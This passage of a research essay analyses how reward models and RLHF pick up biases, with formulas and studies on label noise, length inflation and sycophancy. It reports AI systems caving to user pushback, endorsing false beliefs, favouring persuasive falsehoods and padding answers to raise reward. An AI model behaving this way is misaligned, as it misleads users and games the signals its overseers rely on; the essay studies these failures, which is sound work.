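In another condition, the experimenter described the choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and urged the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models with a clean version of this test, the median rate of giving in was 91%. Asking an AI judge to check its verdict is therefore a weak safeguard if the request hints at the desired answer.

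### What test accuracy hides

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the answer that annotators preferred. Simple arithmetic shows why this test is insensitive to random errors. Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefers answer A, and someone then reverses a random share *s* of all labels. The new share for A is

$$p'=(1-s)\,p+s\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p'-\tfrac12=(1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

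If 75% prefer A and 10% of the labels are reversed, A still wins 70% of the labels, and its reward lead falls from 1.10 to 0.85. With enough data, the preferred answer stays the same until the share of reversed labels, *s*, reaches 50%, at which point the labels are random.

Wu tested this by training two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and a version of Gemma (2 billion), on about 161,000 pairs. The table shows the results for DeBERTa, which was right on about two-thirds of the test pairs when trained on the original labels.

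| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Pairs where its pick differs from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

When 10% of the labels are distorted, accuracy barely changes, although the reward model ranks about one pair in nine differently. Some of those differences would occur anyway between two networks trained from different random starting points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly slow decline on RewardBench, where accuracy was 84% with the original labels, 76% when half of them were arbitrary and 53% when all were.

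The reward margin, the average lead of the preferred answer, fell faster. Wu estimates that it halves when 16% of labels are reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The formula above predicts 25% for close pairs. Reversed labels do harm mainly by changing which answer in a pair scores higher. A smaller margin alone is weak evidence of a worse reward model, although Wu treats it as a loss of signal. If every score were halved, the ranking of answers would stay the same, and so would every best-of-N choice. Training with a divergence penalty would move the language model less, but a developer could compensate by lowering the penalty.

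Label errors seem to matter more on pairs with small margins. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, this time only on the pairs with the smallest margins. DeBERTa then disagreed with the clean model on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the largest margins. People are least sure of their choices on close pairs, and format has the most room to influence them there, so the errors that format causes could be especially damaging.

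I would expect the opposite, though,

 because a wrong label on a clear pair pushes the network harder in the wrong direction than one on a close pair. Wu says only that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. The experiment also reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas annotators who can't decide would get about half of them right. It comes closer to a format that sways most annotators the same way on close calls.

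Wu left the test labels intact, but a developer's test labels usually share the training labels' format, which can inflate test results, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Statistical tests detected even 10% corruption, but only by comparison with reward models trained on clean labels, which developers rarely have.

### A length bias without a preference for length

As Wu corrupted more labels, the reward models relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. With coin-flip labels it fell back to 0.15, but by then the scores had shrunk almost to zero. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order, peaked at this point, at 0.39. (Wu's main text describes a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but these are two different measures.)

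The reward model trained on coin-flip labels still tended to rank longer answers higher, even though those labels contain no information about what anyone prefers. Some length bias can therefore arise without any human preference for length. It is less clear why the model ranked long answers above short ones rather than the reverse, since random labels favour neither. The network's starting point may be responsible, and other networks might behave differently.

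*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models trained on real labels gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When the models strongly favoured one answer, it was usually the longer one, even where annotators had chosen the shorter one.

Wu also tested how corrupted labels affect best-of-N. A small Gemma model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the clean reward model then scored the selected answers. With clean labels, the selected answers scored 0.335 higher than random answers. The gain shrank as corruption increased and vanished with coin-flip labels. Meanwhile, every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of answers grew.

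That last result is unavoidable, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of four, even if the numbers are random. The grader was also trained on the same dataset and has its own bias towards length, so we can't use its grades to infer how people would have rated the picks.

### How training amplifies a small tilt

Random labelling errors mostly shrink the reward gaps between answers. But a format that consistently favours one feature adds a reward for that feature, and training then pushes the model towards it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for answers that endorse a user's false belief, but the algebra applies to any feature.

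Let *g*(*x*, *y*) measure the feature. For example, it could be 1 if an answer opens with a bulleted summary and 0 if it doesn't. Training raises the reward while penalising divergence from the original model, and the exact solution to that problem is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big].$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows with its reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the optimisation pressure, which is one divided by the penalty weight written as β in the earlier training formula. A larger β now means a weaker penalty.

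The new average of the feature is the old average with these weights applied. Subtracting the old average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the feature tend to have higher weights. The feature then becomes more common, whether its reward comes from people's values, the screen layout or a quirk of the network. Under weak pressure, *e*^(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change is approximately

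$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,r).$$

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, this covariance equals *q*(1 − *q*) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without the feature, where *q* is the share of the original model's answers that have it. If the original model never produces the feature, the reward can't make it more common.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has the feature and 60% of annotators prefer it. As before, a 60–40 split means a reward gap of 0.41. If the gap is the same for every such pair, training multiplies the odds of the feature by *e*^(0.41β), or 1.5^β.

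| Pressure β | Share if the feature starts at 50% | Share if it starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 7% |
| 2 | 69% | 11% |
| 5 | 88% | 29% |
| 10 | 98% | 75% |

At β = 1, a model that starts out using the feature 50% of the time ends up using it 60% of the time, which matches the annotators' 60–40 split. At β = 5, it uses the feature 88% of the time, although four in ten annotators prefer responses without it. The weak-pressure approximation is accurate at β = 1 but fails at β = 5, where it gives a share of 101%.

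The divergence penalty doesn't prevent this, because changing the frequency of a single feature adds little divergence. Raising it from 50% to 88% adds only 0.33, a small fraction of the divergence that Stiennon and colleagues' final models reached.

The example assumes that all answers with the feature have one reward and all answers without it have another, but the shares would stay the same if other qualities also affected the reward, as long as those qualities varied in the same way in both groups. The example also assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly and that training reaches the exact solution. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, reward models learn from limited data and training only approximates the solution, which could alter the result.

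Best-of-N obeys a similar law. If *U* is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the change in the feature is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,U^{N-1}\big).$$

Best-of-N selects answers by rank alone, so in the simple example a reward gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.41. Best-of-4 returns an answer with the feature unless all four lack it, so the share of returned answers with the feature is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. When other qualities vary too, a small gap changes fewer ranks and has a weaker effect. In Shapira and colleagues' test, best-of-N made agreement with users' mistakes more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common where the reward favoured corrections.

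### Why a majority vote doesn't set the direction

It seems natural to ask whether most annotators prefer answers with the feature. But the reward depends on how lopsided the votes are, as well as on who wins them. Shapira and colleagues therefore take every mixed pair, in which one answer has the feature and the other doesn't, and average the log-odds:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}{1-P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}\right].$$

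Here *y*₁ has the feature and *y*₀ lacks it. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two scores, so *B* is exactly the difference in average reward between the groups. The sign of *B* gives the direction of change under weak pressure.

Suppose answers that agree with the user beat nine in ten corrections by 60 to 40, but lose to the tenth, an exceptionally clear one, by 99 to 1. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward. Training therefore makes agreement rarer even though it wins most of the votes. At β = 1, agreement falls from 50% to 9% of answers, mostly because the model learns to write the exceptionally clear corrections.

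The average can also fail to predict what happens under stronger pressure. Suppose the corrections are all alike. Nine in ten agreeing answers beat them by 60 to 40, and the rest endorse something so absurd that they lose by 99 to 1. Agreement again wins 54% of the votes, and *B* is again −0.09. Under very weak pressure, agreement declines slightly. But a model can stop writing the absurd answers and keep the other agreeing ones, so once β passes about 0.1, agreement becomes more common than it was at the start. At β = 1 its share is 57%.

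As optimization pressure rises, training's effect on a feature depends more on the highest-scoring answers in each group and less on the group's average. A developer who wants to predict that effect therefore needs to compare the highest-scoring answers with and without the feature.

The statistic *B* can also mislead when no set of scores fits the labels. In one case that Shapira and colleagues construct, with four answers, preferences run in a circle: *c* usually beats *b*, *b* beats *d*, and *d* beats *c*. The average log-odds are 0.32 in favour of the feature, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.07 against it. Shapira and colleagues prove that *B* still gives the right direction if the tilt is large enough relative to the model's errors on mixed pairs, so the direction is least certain for small tilts on contested questions.

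### The same law in real training

Real training moves in small steps and may never reach the exact solution. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version of the law for a single step. Let ω be an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The change in the feature's average is then

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,g).$$

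Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. It holds for any feature that depends only on the prompt and the answer, no matter how training works. But it explains less than the earlier formula, because one can apply it only after observing the new probabilities. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism and don't claim that it forecasts the results of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

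Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on a half-billion-parameter language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, then measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model on 512 other questions.

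When at least half of the training suggestions were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When only 10% or 25% were right, or when training included no suggestions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect at the end. The equation's estimates were within 0.033 of the measured changes in every condition, which mainly confirms that the sampling was accurate.

The example question has four options, so a random suggestion would be right 25% of the time. One that is right half the time is a useful clue for a model that struggles with arithmetic. The model earned reward by following such suggestions, and it kept following them when they were wrong. No annotator took part, and the reward never favoured agreement as such. A model can therefore learn from a correct reward to defer to people, just as Wu's reward model learned from coin flips to favour long answers.

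## The preference for longer answers

Reward models usually give longer answers higher scores, and language models trained against them learn to write more. This isn't always a mistake, since longer answers often contain more information. Length bias is the part of this preference that the content doesn't justify, so nobody can measure it by counting words alone. Wang and colleagues instructed annotators to rate each answer's verbosity relative to what the prompt called for, so two answers of the same length could get opposite ratings.

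Write *c* for the value of an answer's content and ℓ for its length, and suppose the reward is *c* + λℓ. The length bias is λ. Someone who fits a straight line to reward against length will find a slope of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}=\lambda+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

The last term is positive whenever longer answers tend to have better content. If 100 extra words usually bring content worth 0.3 points, and the length itself adds another 0.1, the slope is 0.4 points per 100 words, but three-quarters of it comes from better content.

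A reward model can come to favour length in at least four ways.

| Source | How it works | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers value the extra content | Longer answers contain more of what people want | People keep preferring the longer answer after a close reading, but not when the extra text is padding |
| The format makes length an easy cue | Annotators who are hurried, or told to look for informative answers, use length as a stand-in for quality | Changing the format, instructions or time limit at random changes how often people pick the longer answer |
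| Chosen answers happen to be longer | For example, the more accurate of two models also writes more | The bias shrinks when developers retrain on pairs balanced for length |
| The reward model falls back on length | The labels are noisy or hard to predict, and length is easy to detect | The reward model favours length more than its training labels do |

Only the easy cue is an artifact in the sense used here. If readers value the extra content, preferring longer answers is not a bias. The last two problems come from the choice of training pairs and the training itself, so asking annotators a better question might not remove them.

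### Summaries of Reddit posts

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues expected length to cause trouble, so they kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Their models still learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced people's preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones by about five percentage points, although people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

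Some of that third probably reflected a real improvement in quality. The team pointed out that the better length depends on how much a reader values coverage over conciseness, and training on feedback had improved coverage most.

Another test comes closer to isolating the bias. Annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and then other people and the reward model compared the original and edited versions. The table shows how often the people and the model preferred the edited version.

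| | All improving edits | Edits that made the summary shorter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 82.8% | 62.6% |

The reward model recognised improvements almost as well as people did overall, but it was 14 points behind when the improvement shortened the summary.

### A reward for nothing but length

Three years later, *A Long Way to Go* measured how much of the gain from RLHF comes from length. Singhal and colleagues used three datasets whose preferences came from very different sources. In WebGPT, people compared two answers to an open-ended question. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote one answer under a prompt for good answers and another under a prompt for bad ones, and the first was labeled as preferred without anyone judging either.

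| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over the original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
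| Wins over the original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Always choosing the longer answer would be right in only 56% to 63% of pairs. The reward models weren't very accurate either, so this rule would still achieve 44% to 50% of their improvement over guessing.

To measure how much of the reward gain was not due to length, the team sorted answers into length groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, both before and after training, but the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although answers of any given length score no higher than before. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from this kind of shift toward longer answers.

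The 98% of the gain attributed to length may include real improvements, because an answer that adds a necessary fact also moves into a longer group, and this method attributes the resulting gain to length. The remaining 2% is also uncertain because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few fell into the same length groups as the original ones. In a run with a stronger divergence penalty, where answers averaged only 120 tokens, the share not attributed to length was 15%.

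The team then discarded the reward model and trained on length alone, with the reward

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

which is highest when an answer has exactly *L* tokens. They set *L* to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to the original model's about as often as they preferred answers trained on the learned reward. With 500 test prompts, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

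On WebGPT, the answers trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as those trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, so the experiment doesn't prove that the judges simply counted words. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the divergence penalty stopped the model from repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Still, the learned reward did hardly any better than a target length, despite using thousands of preference labels.

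The team also tested whether the imbalance in the data caused the correlation between reward and length. They removed pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. The correlation disappeared on WebGPT (−0.13) and Stack (−0.09), but remained at 0.62 on RLCD. The imbalance therefore seems to explain much of the correlation in the first two datasets, while the RLCD reward model learned to favor length in some other way. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, so the reward model had apparently learned little besides the preference for length, although removing pairs also left it less data to learn from.

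### Changing the length and nothing else

Correlations can't separate λ from the value of the content. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose an experiment instead: have a language model rewrite an answer to change one feature, then see how the reward changes. The difficulty is that rewriting also fixes typos and changes the tone. Their solution is to rewrite twice. To measure the effect of length on a long answer, one would shorten it, lengthen the short version again, and compare the two rewrites:

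$$\text{effect of length}=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\text{lengthened again})-r(x,\text{shortened})\big].$$

Both versions have been rewritten, so the rewriter's unintended changes should cancel out. Reber and colleagues found that simple comparisons could give substantially different estimates of what leading reward models reward.

The method requires the rewriter to have the same side effects in both directions. I doubt this holds for length, because a language model tends to add facts or examples when it lengthens an answer.

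*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method to vary length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness one at a time, with 100 questions for each feature. Four reward models and three AI judges evaluated the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote decided the human preference. The models favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time.

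The reward models' preference for longer answers is a bigger problem than their preference for lists, even though the preference for lists was stronger. People liked lists about as often as the reward models did, but the reward models often disagreed with people about length, and the AI judges disagreed with people even more. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

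Some details of the experiment make the gap look larger than it may be:

- People could call a tie, which the formula counts as not preferring the wordier version. Reward models almost never produce exact ties.
- The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all five features, but people also often disagree with one another, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' data.
- The wordier versions weren't pure padding. In the paper's example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day.

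A figure of 60% from 100 questions also has a sampling error of about five percentage points. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size because it matches what Stiennon and colleagues found with human-written edits.

AI judges differ widely in how much they favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) were close to neutral. The sampling error is up to 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be due to chance. All five models are now more than a year old.

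Formatting had a stronger effect than length on every judge except Llama, for which the two effects were about equal. When the content was identical, four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings, lists and other markup, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Long answers often have more markup, so an ordinary correlation between length and preference may partly reflect the preference for markup.

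### Answers twice as long

Recent reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and length of 0.37 for a reward model from AllenAI and 0.27 for one from Skywork, although it describes both models as trained to have no length bias. These correlations are lower than those Singhal and colleagues found, but the difference is not good evidence of progress. Singhal and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, while the newer correlations come from RewardBench 2, a test with many different prompts.

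In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models against a Skywork reward model, once in the standard way and once with a smaller reward for longer answers. They tested the models on two chat benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Original: score, tokens | Standard training: score, tokens | Length-controlled: score, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
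| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2, 1,171 | 90.6, 2,343 | 92.8, 1,178 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2, 778 | 53.5, 1,670 | 55.8, 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6, 1,139 | 85.8, 2,374 | 85.9, 1,377 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1, 737 | 33.9, 1,993 | 44.1, 859 |

Standard training doubled the length of the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto and raised its score by 13 points. The length-controlled model gained slightly more with almost no increase in length, so the extra 1,200 tokens per answer weren't needed for the improvement. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell as its answers grew. This is the strongest recent evidence that most of the added length was bias rather than content, though automated graders, not people, score the answers on these benchmarks.

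Long answers also have causes other than reward models. Rubrics that mainly reward including information lengthen answers, as in the medical experiments described earlier. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the growth for reasoning models probably comes from training on problems with checkable solutions, where extra steps can help the model reach the right answer.

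*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduced YapBench, a set of prompts that need only a short answer. Newer and more capable models weren't consistently briefer. Some gave nearly minimal answers to factual questions but wrote far too much when a prompt was unclear or asked for one line of code. A single preference for length wouldn't produce this pattern. The paper attributes much of the excess to habits of presentation and teaching.

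### Where length made no difference

Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer answers. The answers people preferred and the answers they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. When GPT-3.5 compared the answers, the preferred ones were slightly shorter, averaging 49.0 words against 50.2. Length also showed no trend across people's scores, averaging between 45 and 50 words at every score from 2 to 7.

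This counts against the idea that comparing two answers automatically makes people choose the longer one. But the answers all came from one small model, and the team had capped them at 128 tokens. An annotator can read 50 words in a quarter of a minute, so has little need to judge by length. Equal average lengths could also hide opposite preferences, if people chose longer answers to some prompts and shorter ones to others. Bansal and colleagues caution that people may still prefer longer answers in general.

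Complete answers often require more words. Soumik's experiment included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was the longer one cut off. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of those pairs, including the two judges that did not prefer padded answers. A reward model with no correlation between reward and length would therefore perform badly on many prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes features like length as partly informative about quality, and argues that preference data alone can't fully show which features are relevant and which are spurious.

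### Asking people about length

There is little good data on how long people say they want answers to be, and what they say doesn't always match how they read. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 participants put health questions to two AI systems, one of which gave longer answers. Participants tended to skim the longer answers for relevant information, but when researchers asked about length, they tended to say they valued these more comprehensive answers. Six preferred the system with shorter answers, and three preferred the one with longer answers. The systems also differed in how they asked clarifying questions, so length may not explain these preferences. YapBench doesn't provide the missing data, because its designers decided which prompts deserve short answers.

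*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) provides better evidence that people use length as a cue. In its experiments, people read a language model's answer with an explanation and stated how confident they were that the answer was correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An annotator who can't check an answer could easily make the same mistake. However, the experiments measured confidence rather than preference, and someone can believe an answer and still prefer a shorter one.

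Instructions could encourage annotators to prefer longer answers. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) blame length bias partly on annotators being "always instructed to choose more informative responses", which are usually longer. "Always" is too strong, because Anthropic let its workers decide what "helpful" meant, and HelpSteer3's guidelines favoured the shorter answer in a tie.

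Instructions can also tell annotators to discount length. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked annotators to treat each summary's length as its budget. Given a 100-token summary and a 200-token one, they chose the one that made better use of its budget. Length then had no significant effect on judgments of quality, whereas it had been an important factor for the Reddit summaries. This suggests that people can set length aside when given exact instructions for doing so, but it doesn't prove it, because no control group judged the book summaries without the instruction, and the project also set limits on length.

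AI judges seem harder to instruct. When Tripathi and colleagues had AI judges compare answers, the judges tended to choose the wordy, assertive or flattering version, even when told to consider only the formatting rules. Soumik found that scoring criteria and step-by-step reasoning improved some judges' agreement with people, but didn't test a plain instruction to ignore length, which many developers include in their prompts.

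### Elicitation, data or training?

The edited Reddit summaries give a rough estimate of where the reward model's preference for longer summaries comes from. People accepted shortening edits 7.7 points less often than improving edits in general, and the reward model accepted them 20.2 points less often, so people's reluctance was about 38% as large as the model's. This 38% includes any real taste for fuller summaries as well as the effect of the format, and perhaps the effect of some shortening edits being only slight improvements. The format's direct share is therefore probably well below 38%. Since the people in this test also compared summaries two at a time, the format's direct effect is already counted in their 38%, and the other 62% must come from the choice of training pairs or from the training itself.

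That is one dataset from 2020, but other evidence points the same way. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the strongest preference for longer answers was in RLCD, where no annotator answered any question. Wu's reward model tended to rank longer answers higher even after training on labels chosen by coin flip. Neither result has to be explained by a question format that favours length.

Elicitation could still matter more than 38% suggests, because training can amplify a small preference for length. On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23. If every long answer had that advantage over every short one, then by the formula from the previous section, a model that starts out writing long answers half the time would write them 76% of the time at an optimisation pressure of 5 and 91% at a pressure of 10. If the comparison format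 caused this preference, it would have made the model very wordy by changing fewer than six choices in a hundred. WebGPT used only one format, so its data can't show whether the format was the cause.

For human labels, most of the measured bias seems to come from the data and the training, though elicitation contributes an unknown part of the initial bias. For AI judges, elicitation probably contributes more. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, restyling the losing answer, for instance by making it wordier, changed far more verdicts when judges compared answers than when they scored them separately. A developer who collects comparisons from such judges may therefore put much of the length bias into the labels before training starts.

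## The preference for answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy means endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example. If someone asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer or they are just imagining it, the chatbot will probably agree that films are getting longer. It will probably also agree with someone who asks whether films are getting shorter, and at least one of those answers must be wrong.

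A preference for agreement isn't always a mistake, because users are often right. The word "sycophancy" covers several behaviours that need different tests. For example, if a user writes that they shouted at their sister for vaccinating her son because they believe vaccines cause autism, a sycophantic reply could accept the false claim about vaccines, approve of the shouting, or do both.

- Agreeing with a false claim would mean confirming that vaccines cause autism. Anyone can check this against the evidence.
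- Flattery would mean praising the user as an unusually caring relative. No fact settles how much praise is too much.
- Emotional support would mean acknowledging that family arguments are upsetting. A chatbot can do this and still correct the claim about vaccines, so support isn't sycophantic in itself. It becomes sycophantic if the chatbot adds that the user was right to shout.

When there are no facts to check, researchers can test for sycophancy by comparing two judgements from the same model. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) first asked models to judge an unspecified person's opinion or action, then had them reply to a user who described it as their own. A model that criticises the stranger but reassures the user is probably being sycophantic.

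People can recognise sycophancy fairly reliably if they have a written definition. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators checked whether the user had given a cue, whether the reply had shifted towards it, and whether the shift had made the reply worse. Pairs of annotators agreed on the final verdict 86% of the time on average. But the pilot had only 48 conversations, and two of the annotators had co-written the paper.

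### Do people's labels reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them.

| Behaviour | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased feedback | The user says they like, dislike or wrote a poem, argument or solution | Feedback was more positive when the user liked or wrote the text, and more negative when they disliked it |
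| Giving in | The user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Biased answers | The user tentatively suggests a wrong answer | Accuracy fell by up to 27% (Llama 2) |
| Repeating mistakes | The user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet | Assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked |

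Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the team looked for the cause in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more polite. The team then predicted people's choices from the features:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\varphi_i\Big)$$

Here φ_i is 1 if answer *A* has more of feature *i*, −1 if *B* has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α_i measures how much feature *i* counts when the other features are held equal. This formula predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

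Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, about the same as the gap for longer answers in WebGPT. Training could amplify a gap of this size considerably.

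However, the regression doesn't show that people rewarded sycophancy, because its measure of agreement can also count answers that correctly follow a request. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the person's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and a recipe without meat matches the preferences of someone who asked for a vegetarian recipe.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by separating valid claims from invalid ones. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they said. In three datasets, the team then compared the answers people preferred with those they rejected. The margin in the table is the share of pairs where the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable.

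| | Anthropic helpfulness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
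| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Part of this preference is harmless, since people favoured agreement when the user's factual claim was valid. But on Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreement was largest for invalid claims about morals and relationships. The smallest groups in the analysis had just over 100 comparisons, so some of these margins could be off by several points, and the −2.3 margin may not differ from zero.

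Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that annotators generally prefer flattery. That seems right, but a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn from the valid ones that agreement is good in general.

### Convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether evaluators would choose a persuasive falsehood over the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty according to the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they instructed a model to write deceptive paragraphs supporting it and kept the best of 4,096. Five crowd workers then chose between this paragraph and a correction that explained the error.

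The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up and, unlike the users in the prompts, they didn't hold the beliefs themselves. Their mistakes therefore mostly show how hard it is to spot a well-written falsehood. Some of the harder "misconceptions" are debatable, such as the claim that learning languages improves critical thinking, and the team acknowledges that a few may be true.

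The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the deceptive paragraph higher than a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. The bare correction was only a sentence long and gave no reasons, which makes this result less alarming. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the deceptive paragraph. For the hardest misconceptions, though, the deceptive paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time, with a sampling error of around nine points because there were only about 33 of them.

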